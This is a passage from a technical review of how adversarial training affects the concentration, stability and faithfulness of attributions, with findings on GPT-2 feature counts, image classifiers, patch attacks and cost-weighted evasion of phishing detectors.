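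The disagreement could also come partly from the autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues warn that poor reconstruction can lower their feature count. If a standard network is harder to reconstruct, as Gorton and Lewis found, the same autoencoder may miss more of its features, which would make the increase under adversarial training look larger than it is.

### Internal features in a language model

The evidence for fewer internal features is more consistent in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, also by Elimadi, continues training one trained copy in two ways on the same billion tokens of text. The robust version trains partly on attacked inputs. The attack changes the vectors that represent the words, within an ℓ2 budget, but not the words themselves.

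The main test is to name the recipient in an unfinished sentence with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Both versions answer more than 99% of these prompts correctly, so a difference in ability cannot explain the results.

| Measurement on this task | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features active at the relevant words | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that hold 90% of the attribution | 343 | 276 |
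| The same, as a share of the active features | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| Connections needed to recover 70% of the behaviour | 512 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed to recover 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed to recover 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model reaches 90% of the attribution with fewer features because fewer are active. Attribution is no more unequal among the active features, and reaching 90% takes a slightly larger share of them. The lower counts held for all three autoencoders trained on each model. On a second task, predicting a year later than a given one, the count also fell, from 90 features to 63, but the robust model was worse at that task and may have used fewer features simply because it was doing less.

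The last three rows of the table cover the model's components and the connections between them, without using an autoencoder. The method ranks all 32,491 connections by importance and keeps the top ones. It replaces the signals in the rest with those they would carry if the names were swapped, then measures how much of the original behaviour remains.

The size of the large gaps at 90% and 95% depends on the exact threshold, because the curve is nearly flat there. With 1,000 connections, the robust model recovers 91% of the behaviour and the standard model 87%, but the standard model then improves so slowly that it needs 4,000 connections to reach 90%. The robust advantage at these two levels also appeared in other robust models with different attack settings and in a pair trained on different text. At 70%, however, the standard model needed fewer connections in the main comparison.

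The variation in the models' activity hardly changed. The participation ratio of its variance across directions fell from 3.82 to 3.72 in a 768-dimensional space. This ratio depends mostly on the few largest directions and is barely affected by changes among the many small ones. In a separate fit that excluded the five largest, variance declined slightly faster from one direction to the next in the robust model. Adversarial training can thus reduce the number of internal features a model uses for a task by about a quarter while barely changing the main directions of activity.

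GPT-2 lost features while some of the image networks gained them, but the networks differ in too many ways for us to tell why. GPT-2 had learned its task before adversarial training began, and the attack altered its word vectors. Its autoencoder was trained on a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the network, so it could have missed a gain in deeper layers like the one in the ResNet-18.

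### Directions among the weights

An older result in favour of fewer dimensions concerns the network's weights. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured how sharply the loss on test images curves when the weights move in different directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction i and z is a fixed positive constant, the effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}.$$

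Each direction counts as almost one dimension if its curvature is far above z, and almost none if it is far below. The total is roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights would noticeably affect the loss. It doesn't count inputs or directions of internal activity.

Adversarially trained networks nearly always had a lower effective dimensionality than standard ones. The reductions that Khachaturov and Mullins quantify come from adding adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. These reductions average 19% to 24% for three network designs, and about 30% with additional training data. But adversarial weight perturbation is meant to flatten the loss around the trained weights, so one would expect it to lower effective dimensionality almost by construction.

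The measure also depends on the overall scale of the curvature. With z = 1, curvatures of 9 and 1 give an effective dimensionality of 1.4. Dividing both by ten lowers it to 0.56, although one direction is still nine times as curved as the other. A fall in effective dimensionality can therefore mean that the loss has become flatter in every direction, much as an input gradient can shrink without becoming more concentrated. Some networks without adversarial training also departed from the trend linking the measure to robustness, namely ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks (an older design) on the CIFAR datasets.

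### The images a network accepts

One can also leave the inside of the network alone and ask how varied the inputs are that it places in a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as

$$\{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\},$$

where D is the number of inputs and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives the class. For "cat", this is the set of all possible images that the network is more than 90% sure show a cat, whatever they look like to a person.

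To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change it to make "cat" more probable, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 90%. They do this for many noise images and compute the participation ratio of the variance across the resulting images. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, the ratio is about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

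Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement for 18 networks and found that the value falls as robust accuracy rises. In the most robust networks, which classify about 70% of attacked images correctly, the average over classes is still around 250, but the value varies a lot between classes. One of these networks had values of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and the sampled images of all three were recognisable. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the values ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked like noise.

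ImageNet networks show the same trend at a larger scale. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of 150,528 input dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP matched as wide a range of images to a string of random letters as to "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to these large sets, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid grows by about 1/6 for each dimension the ellipsoid lacks.

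The participation ratio measures how the samples spread, which depends on where the search starts. Strictly, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for both robust and standard networks, because a network's probabilities change continuously and an image just inside the set can move a little in any direction and remain inside. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in every direction. A standard network needs only a tiny change to become confident, so its samples are still almost pure noise. A value near 3,060 therefore largely reflects how easy the network is to fool.

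The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people would confidently call a wider range of images a cat than a collection of photographs contains. A photograph of a cat with faint static over it still looks like a cat, but CIFAR-10 does not contain every such variation. The range of images that people would accept is probably still far narrower than the standard network's.

A low participation ratio for a perceptual manifold does not mean that the network uses few inputs. If a network depended on the same ten inputs everywhere, the search would leave noise in the other 3,062, and the participation ratio would be in the thousands. For the sets with the lowest ratios, the search moved the noise images by a squared distance of about 600. No input can change by more than 1, and the search does not move inputs that have no influence, so the network must use at least about 600 of the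 3,072 inputs.

This is compatible with the moderate concentration that Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, where the robust network's input gradient had a Gini index of 0.74, equivalent to about a quarter of the features. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few fixed pixels decide the class. A small set of pixels could still matter near any one photograph, because a search that begins in noise passes through many images and the influential pixels can change along the way.

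## Does concentration make attributions better explanations?

A concentrated attribution is brief, which is one thing people want from an explanation. They also want nearly identical inputs to get nearly identical attributions, the attribution to describe what the model really does, and the highlighted features to look relevant to a person, but concentration does not guarantee any of these.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the attribution highlights a single column, the applicant's postcode. This explanation is brief. It is stable if an applicant with almost the same details gets the same explanation, and it is faithful if the postcode determined the score. A loan officer may still find it implausible, because a postcode should not decide a loan. If the explanation is faithful, it is useful even though it is implausible, because it exposes a fault in the model.

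*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists compactness, continuity, correctness and coherence as separate properties. It also lists completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes a similar distinction within faithfulness, between omitting features that matter (false negatives) and including features that do not (false positives). An attribution that names only the postcode has a false negative if income also influenced the refusal.

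### Stability in one-layer networks

Chalasani and colleagues proved a link between adversarial training and the stability of integrated gradients. They began with the largest change in the attributions that an ℓ∞ budget allows,

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| IG^F(x', u) - IG^F(x, u) \big\|_1 ,$$

where F is the model's output and u the baseline. They then made two substitutions. The loss L for the correct label replaces F, and a single attribution, which divides the change in loss between x′ and x among the features, replaces the difference between two attributions. With this version as a penalty, they showed that

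$$L(x, y) + \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| IG^{L}(x, x') \big\|_1 \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y).$$

The left side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for unstable attributions, and the right side is the adversarial loss. The theorem covers the same one-layer models, including logistic regression, as their result on weight updates, but does not require independent features.

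The closed form for integrated gradients shows why the two sides agree. The penalty for a change δ is the average slope of the loss between the two inputs, multiplied by the sum of all $|w_i \delta_i|$, which is at most ε‖w‖₁. Because the loss is convex, its average slope is greatest when every component of δ increases the loss. The worst-case attack therefore maximises both factors, and their product equals the resulting rise in loss.

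The weak point is the substitution, which Chalasani and colleagues justify only intuitively. The original and the substitute are equal for a linear function but can differ greatly for the logistic loss. For a confidently classified example with a margin of 10, a baseline of zero and a budget that can lower the margin by 1, the penalty is about 0.00008. If the attacker instead raises some inputs and lowers others so that the margin stays at 10, the attributions of the loss can change by a total of about 0.07, nearly 900 times as much, so adversarial training would hardly penalise this instability.

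### Two measures of stability in deep networks

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal and colleagues tested stability in deep networks and found that two measures gave opposite results. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset, they trained a standard network, a robust network and a robust network with an internal smoothing step. They then compared the three on 1,000 images that all of them classified correctly.

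The first measure compares an image's attribution maps before and after adding random noise that doesn't change the network's prediction. It uses structural similarity, an index of how alike two pictures look. Standard networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets, and adversarial training improved their stability.

The second measure, relative output stability, divides the change in the attributions by the change in the network's class scores. For attributions φ and class scores z, it is the largest value of

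$$\frac{\big\| \, (\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')) / \varphi(x) \, \big\|}{\| z(x) - z(x') \|}$$

over nearby inputs x′ that get the same answer. The division in the numerator is feature by feature, and a small floor keeps the denominator away from zero. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable explanation. In the table, each cell gives the standard network, then the robust one, then the robust one with smoothing.

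| Dataset | Attribution method | Gini index | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated gradients | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 |
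| ImageNette | Input gradient | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Integrated gradients | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised the Gini index and worsened relative output stability in all six comparisons. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust network's explanation can fluctuate even when the network's output barely changes.

Part of this may come from how the metric is calculated. It divides the relative change in the attribution map by the change in class scores, which is smaller for a robust network by design, so the same change in the map gives a larger ratio. Relative changes are also larger for attributions close to zero, and a concentrated map has many of these. A change of 0.001 is 0.2% of an attribution of 0.5 but 100% of an attribution of 0.001. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately, with absolute changes in the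 attributions, would show how much real instability remains.

The smoothing step comes after the network's first block of layers. It blurs each grid of internal values with a 3 × 3 filter, mixes the blurred grids using learned weights and adds the result to the originals. This is meant to reduce the abrupt differences between neighbouring internal values that make the input gradient change quickly. Smoothing improved structural similarity further, most clearly on ImageNette, and left the Gini index within 0.01 of the robust network's.

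Smoothing recovered only some of the lost output stability. The smoothed network did better than the plain robust one in all six comparisons, but never quite as well as the standard one, and for input gradients on CIFAR-10 the improvement was only 0.01. Differences that small may mean little, since the paper reports the value for the smoothed CIFAR-10 network with integrated gradients as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The results also depended on the type of filter. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the value for input gradients to 10.01, better than the standard network, but raised the value for integrated gradients to 11.94, worse than no filter at all.

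Attributions can be stable without adversarial training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) searched for small changes to an image that change the direction of the attribution vector as much as possible while barely changing the output. Their measure of sensitivity is close to 0 if the vector keeps its direction and can approach 2 if it reverses. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, sensitivity averaged 0.61 after standard training and 0.21 after adversarial training. Standard training with a larger learning rate lowered it to 0.10 and gave 83% accuracy, against 78% for adversarial training. Sensitivity varies widely around these averages, but their ranking is enough to show that a network need not be robust to have stable attributions.

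The same experiments show that a stable explanation can be useless. Replacing the network's activation function with a smoother one after training reduced the explanation's sensitivity to 0.00, but it also reduced the network's accuracy to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

Concentration can even work against stability in transformers, where people often use attention weights as the explanation. These weights show how much the network draws on each patch of the image and normally add up to one. An attacker cannot change them much if they have to stay nearly equal, but may be able to move them from one patch to another if they can concentrate on a single patch. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved a version of this using entropy, and in their experiments larger learning rates made attention maps more localised and more sensitive.

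### Do the highest-ranked pixels carry the information?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest input gradients are the ones that help to identify the class. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network, standard or robust, and rank the pixel values in every image by the size of their gradient.
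2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%, setting everything else to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means that the highly ranked pixels are more informative than the low-ranked ones. A random ranking scores zero on average.

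Standard networks gave mixed results. A small fully connected network passed on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST it did no better than a random ranking at most values of k. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest.

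Robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores. On SVHN with k at 10%, the robust networks beat the standard network by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

Concentration cannot be the direct cause, because DiffROAR uses only the ranking of the pixels. Squaring every gradient entry would concentrate the map further without changing the score. Networks trained against ℓ2 changes also passed, although Lunk and colleagues' explanation for sparse gradients relies on an ℓ∞ budget. Adversarial training may therefore improve the ranking through a different mechanism from the one that concentrates the map.

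Because of the retraining, a positive score is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness to the original network. The positions of the blanks can reveal the class. If a ranking always picks out the outline of a shirt, a network can recognise the shirt from the pattern of blanks without using the remaining pixel values.

### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset, where the informative region of every image is known, to avoid relying on retrained networks. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

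The standard networks' input gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit on top in every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. They concluded that a standard network's gradient "leaks", meaning that for a given image it also highlights the places where the digit appears in other images.

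They proved this for a simplified dataset and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The smallest version of the dataset has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, matching the label, and the other nine are zero. By the theorem, a classifier with the largest possible margin has equally large gradients at the first five inputs and zero gradients at the last five. The trained standard network behaved this way, while one trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.35 had a large gradient only at the nonzero input.

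Simple arithmetic suggests why. A model that adds up the first five inputs gives a score of 1 to an example with a signal of +1. An attacker can lower all five inputs by 0.35, which brings the score to −0.75. A network that ignores inputs of size 0.35 or less resists this attack, because the signal is still at least 0.65. At the original example, its gradient is nonzero only at the signal. Each example's map then has one feature instead of five, though the network still uses all five across the dataset. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in real image networks.

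The standard network's gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it does not show which input produced the current output. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline do show this, even for the model that adds up five inputs, because they assign the entire attribution to the only input that differs from zero. A better attribution method may therefore remove some of the advantage of robust networks.

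### Faithfulness tests on real images

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-ranked pixels in stages and fills the gaps with a noisy blend of their neighbours. This keeps the image reasonably natural, so the method does not require retraining the network. The score is the average drop in the network's output, and a higher score means the network depends more on the pixels ranked highest in the map. Each cell again gives scores for the standard, robust and smoothed robust networks.

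| Dataset | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 |

Adversarial training raised the faithfulness score in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two. The gains do not track the increases in concentration. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gini index of the input gradient rose by 0.20, but faithfulness fell by 0.01. With integrated gradients on ImageNette, the Gini index rose by only 0.03, while faithfulness rose by 0.07.

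Comparing such scores between networks is risky, because they also depend on how the networks respond to damaged images. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) provides an example with two tests. The Deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a faster fall in the class probability gives a better score. The Insertion test adds those pixels first, and a faster rise gives a better score. Robust networks did better on Deletion, while standard networks always did better on Insertion. Both scores correlated strongly with the classifier's confidence. A less confident network gives lower probabilities throughout, which improves its Deletion score and worsens its Insertion score, so these results may be poor evidence about the maps themselves.

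### What people find convincing

Robust networks produce attribution maps that look better to people. Tsipras and colleagues observed that robust networks' gradients follow edges and other visible parts of an object, while standard networks' gradients look like noise. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* found that maps from robust networks were also better at pointing to the labelled object. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims about alignment with human vision rested mostly on visualisations, without an in-depth study of robust models.

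Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate input-gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students did not know which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and later chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side.

| Network | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
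|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Robust | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Robust, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Most of the improvement came with adversarial training, and smoothing added a little more. Some students said the plain robust maps were sharper but incomplete and missed structure around the object, so a map can apparently show too little for its readers.

The ratings measure persuasion. The students were not asked to predict what a network would do or to spot its mistakes, which would have tested whether the maps helped them understand it. They trusted the robust networks more, although those networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from both datasets. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also notes that robust models give more plausible explanations, but that the faithfulness of those explanations is hard to measure.

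A network whose attribution maps look right may still classify images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 leading robust ImageNet models with human judgments of 1,008 images. The models agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of the images, while the human judgments were consistent enough to allow about 86% to 88% agreement. More robust models were not better aligned with human judgments.

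### Useful evidence that a robust model ignores

An explanation can accurately describe a robust model and still leave out evidence that would help with the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition under which a faithful explanation describes how the model reaches its answer, which may differ from a correct argument for that answer. If a model doesn't use half of the evidence in a scan, a faithful attribution map must omit that half too.

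Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether medical images contain such evidence. Their "nonrobust features" are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny adversarial change can reverse. To isolate these, they started with images that a standard network classified correctly. They chose a random wrong class for each image, changed its pixels by at most 4/255 until the network predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a specialist because only the nonrobust features match the labels.

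A new network trained on these images still did well on ordinary test images with their true labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, was 59% on tissue slides with nine classes (PathMNIST), where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays with two classes (PneumoniaMNIST). The fragile patterns therefore contain information about the diagnosis, at least for images from the same source.

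Mouton and colleagues also compared standard networks with robust ones trained by TRADES. They tested both on the original test images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy for the tissue slides and for a set of retinal scans (OctMNIST).

| Dataset | Standard, original images | Robust, original images | Standard, corrupted images | Robust, corrupted images |
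|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

On all five datasets, the robust networks scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower than the standard ones on the original images. They scored 8 to 33 points higher on the corrupted images, except on PneumoniaMNIST, where the standard network did better. So whether a robust model's omissions matter depends on where a hospital would use it. Its maps leave out evidence that would improve the diagnosis when new scans closely resemble the training data, but much of that evidence is unreliable if the scanner or the image quality may change.

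Ignoring fragile patterns may not account for the whole loss of accuracy, because adversarial training may also make the remaining patterns harder to learn. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, all the networks had the same design and the corruptions were artificial. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how concentrated the attributions were, so their results concern the evidence a robust model uses, however concentrated its attribution map is. In their example of a kidney CT scan, the robust network's map stays on the relevant anatomy when an attacker alters the scan slightly, while the standard network's map looks like noise and changes markedly. A clinician would probably prefer the robust map, but it does not explain the decisions of the standard network, which is more accurate on ordinary scans.

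## Does concentration make a model easier or harder to attack?

A model that depends on few inputs gives an attacker fewer useful inputs to change, but each one affects the output more. Concentration tends to make a model harder to attack when the attacker is limited to small changes to every input, and easier to attack when the attacker can make large changes to only a few.

### The same model against three attackers

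The earlier example of one strong feature, with mean 1, and 100 weak ones, with mean 0.1, shows both effects. The table compares the model that adds up all 101 features with one that uses only the strong feature. For each model, it gives the smallest attack that brings the average score to zero or below.

| What limits the attacker | All 101 features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change to each feature (ℓ∞) | 0.11 | 1 |
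| Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2) | 1.09 | 1 |
| Number of features changed, each by up to 2 (ℓ0) | 6 | 1 |

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the concentrated model withstands changes about nine times as large as the other model does. Under an ℓ2 limit, the two models are almost equally robust. If the attacker can change a few features a lot, the attack succeeds after one edit on the concentrated model and after six on the other.

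The concentrated model does well against the ℓ∞ attacker because dropping the weak features cuts the sum of the absolute weights from 101 to 1, while the score falls only from 11 to 1. Only that sum matters to this attacker, but how it is divided among the features matters a lot if an attacker can change only k features, by up to R each. This second attacker can lower the score by R times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. An attacker who can change only the k90 features with the largest weights can therefore lower the score by at least 90% as much as one who can change every feature by the same amount.

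Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget prepares a network only for the attacker in the first row. Its objective does not penalize heavy reliance on a few pixels, as long as small changes to those pixels do little harm.

### Large changes to a few pixels

Duan and colleagues call this reliance the "inequality phenomenon" and tested whether it is a practical weakness. They added noise to the important features or covered them up, and reported that this easily fooled ℓ∞-trained models.

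Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own pairs of networks. The table shows how often patches over the highest-scoring regions caused a mistake.

| Colour of the patches | ImageNet-100, standard | ImageNet-100, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 8.3% | 10.9% | 36.1% | 18.0% |
| Black | 17.6% | 32.3% | 56.2% | 40.5% |
| White | 13.7% | 40.8% | 52.2% | 40.9% |

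The rates apparently count only images that the network classified correctly before the change, since the robust network gets 29% of unaltered ImageNet-100 images wrong. On ImageNet-100, white patches fooled the robust network three times as often as the standard one, but on CIFAR-100 the robust network was fooled less often with every colour. So not all robust networks have this weakness. It appeared on ImageNet-100, where adversarial training had greatly increased concentration, and not on CIFAR-100, where the increase was modest, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

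An attacker does not need to know which pixels matter. On ImageNet-100, the robust network was also more vulnerable than the standard one when Chen and colleagues put strong noise on randomly chosen pixels. The robust network did better against weaker noise, which they tested with ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs damaged in standard ways at five levels of severity. With Gaussian noise, its error rate was 5% at the lowest severity, against 15% for the standard network. The rates were 38% and 66% at the middle level. At the highest level the robust network's advantage had almost gone, with rates of 92% and 96%.

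To explain the effect of a patch, Chen and colleagues treat the score as linear. Suppose a patch of brightness c replaces k pixels whose brightness has mean μ and variance σ². If $w_i$ is the gradient at pixel i, the expected squared change in the score is

$$(c - \mu)^2 \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \Big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2 .$$

The first term contains a signed sum, so pixels that change the score in the same direction reinforce one another and those that change it in opposite directions cancel. Under the patches on ImageNet-100, the standard network's squared signed sum was 169, almost the same as its sum of squares, 166, as expected if the signs were random. For the robust network the figures were 8.75 and 1.12, so its important pixels mostly change the score in the same direction. Grey patches do the least damage, and the formula suggests this is because grey is closest to the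 average brightness of a photograph.

However, both of the robust network's figures are far below the standard network's. By this formula, a patch should change the robust network's score much less, yet that network makes more mistakes. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. On images it classifies correctly, the standard network gives the right class an average probability of 97%, compared with 77% for the robust network, so the standard network's score can fall further before its answer changes. The linear formula may also be inaccurate for a change as large as a patch. If much of the standard network's gradient is erratic, the formula will overstate the effect of covering a whole region.

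The patches and the noise are weaker than a full ℓ0 attack, which would search for the most harmful pixels to change and the most harmful values to give them. The tests therefore understate what an attacker limited only by the number of pixels could do. They also don't show which network would better resist such an attacker, because the search might help more against one network than the other.

### Making a robust network less concentrated

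Chen and colleagues' remedy is input gradient distillation, the method that aligns a robust network's input gradients with those of an already trained standard network. If g is the gradient of the network in training and $g_{\text{std}}$ is the standard network's, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda \, \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{std}}}{\|g\|_2 \, \|g_{\text{std}}\|_2},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial training loss and λ sets the strength of the alignment. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction. It does not depend on their lengths. The robust network can therefore keep its small gradient, which protects it against ℓ∞ attacks, and still divide that gradient among the pixels more as the standard network does.

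The next table compares distillation at λ = 4 with a simpler remedy, adding black patches to the training images. All error rates are for ImageNet-100, and the noise is at the middle severity level.

| Change to the image | Robust | Robust, trained with black patches | Robust, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patches | 10.9% | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Black patches | 32.3% | 21.2% | 18.0% |
| White patches | 40.8% | 39.9% | 24.2% |
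| Gaussian noise | 38.2% | 42.4% | 23.6% |

Training with black patches helped mainly against black patches and made the network worse against noise. Distillation helped against everything in the table, most of all against strong noise, where it lowered the error rate by up to 60 percentage points when the noise hit the most important pixels and by up to 50 when it hit random ones.

At this setting, distillation lowers accuracy under ℓ∞ attack by about two points. It also requires a trained standard network and extra computation for the gradients. A weak setting helps little against patches. At λ = 1, the error under white patches was still 38.3%, possibly because the important pixels remained clustered. The benefit also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, even the strongest setting lowered the error under white patches by less than two points. Chen and colleagues found larger gains against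 noise on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100, and they suggest that spreading sensitivity equally across pixels matters more when there are more pixels.

### When every edit has a price

Unlike pixels, which are all equally easy to change, the columns of a table often differ in how hard they are to change. The owner of a fraudulent website can rewrite its links in an hour but cannot make its domain name ten years old. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, accounted for these differences when testing four phishing detectors: logistic regression and three methods that combine many decision trees. None of the four had adversarial training, so the results concern the effect of these differences, not the effect of making a model robust.

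The data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each with the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate). An attacker can only raise values. Each step up in a surface feature, such as how the page handles its links, counts as 1 unit, which stands for a change that takes less than a day. Each step up in an infrastructure feature, such as the age of the domain, counts as 4 units, which stands for a change that takes weeks. For each phishing site that a detector had caught, a search found the set of edits with the fewest total units that would make the detector accept the site.

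The robustness concentration index measures how far these cheapest evasions rely on the same features. If $N_j$ is the number of edits to feature j across all of them, then

$$RCI_k = \frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } N_j}{\text{sum of all } N_j}.$$

If edits were spread evenly across the 30 features, RCI₃ would be 0.10. It actually ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The median evasion cost was only 2 for all four detectors, although they were 93% to 97% accurate on unaltered sites.

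This index does not measure how concentrated the detector is. A feature can strongly influence the score and still have an $N_j$ of zero because it is too hard to change. RCI₃ may also be high for a detector that spreads its weight over all 30 features, if only three of them are easy to change. A Gini index of attributions would not show either of these facts.

Allagan and colleagues also gave the detectors fewer features. The results below are for XGBoost, the most accurate of the four. In the row marked "strict", no attacker can make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate.

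| Features | Accuracy | Median cost of evasion | RCI₃ | Sites that cannot evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 96.5% | 2 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 7 surface features | 86.9% | 1 | 0.88 | 0% |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | 90.4% | 2 | 0.99 | 0% |
| The same 8, strict | 90.4% | 2 | 1.00 | 19% |

Relying mostly on infrastructure did not raise the median cost, because the set of eight still included one feature that was easy to change, the state of the site's security certificate. Almost every lowest-cost evasion began by changing it. Under the strict rules, some sites whose certificate already looked legitimate had no easy edit left and could not get past the detector. Concentration on a few features can therefore protect a model if all of them are hard to change, but a single easy one can remove most of that protection.

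Allagan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the choice of classifier cannot overcome features that can be edited at low cost. They prove that if a fraction α of the detected sites can evade with one edit at the lowest cost, then at least a fraction α have an evasion cost no higher than that. This is true almost by definition, and α depends on the classifier. A classifier that gave the low-cost features no weight would have an α of zero, even if those features stayed in the data. With all 30 features, α was only about 0.31, too low for the result to determine the median evasion cost. The agreement among the four detectors is evidence about ordinary training, but it does not rule out a different result from training against edits with assigned costs.

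The prices are judgments, but the pattern held when they were changed. Doubling the price of surface edits doubled the median cost and left the same three features at the top. The dataset is old and omits signals that current detectors use, such as visual similarity to a genuine site.

### Removing inputs on purpose

If relying on many weak inputs makes a model fragile, a defender might remove those inputs before training. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared two ways to do this in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces an image's pixels with a few weighted sums, one for each of the directions in which the images vary most, and each sum generally uses every pixel. Sparse PCA restricts each sum to a few pixels.

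For a linear classifier on top of the sums, they derive the largest change that provably cannot alter the answer. Under an ℓ∞ budget it is

$$\epsilon^{*}(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^{\top} u\|_1},$$

where m(x) is the margin, W holds the weights of the sums and u holds the classifier's weights. $W^{\top}u$ is simply the weight of each original pixel. Suppose a sum with Euclidean length 1 uses 100 pixels with weight 0.1 each. Its ℓ1 norm is 10. A sum of the same length that uses four pixels with weight 0.5 has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so for the same margin it withstands a change five times as large.

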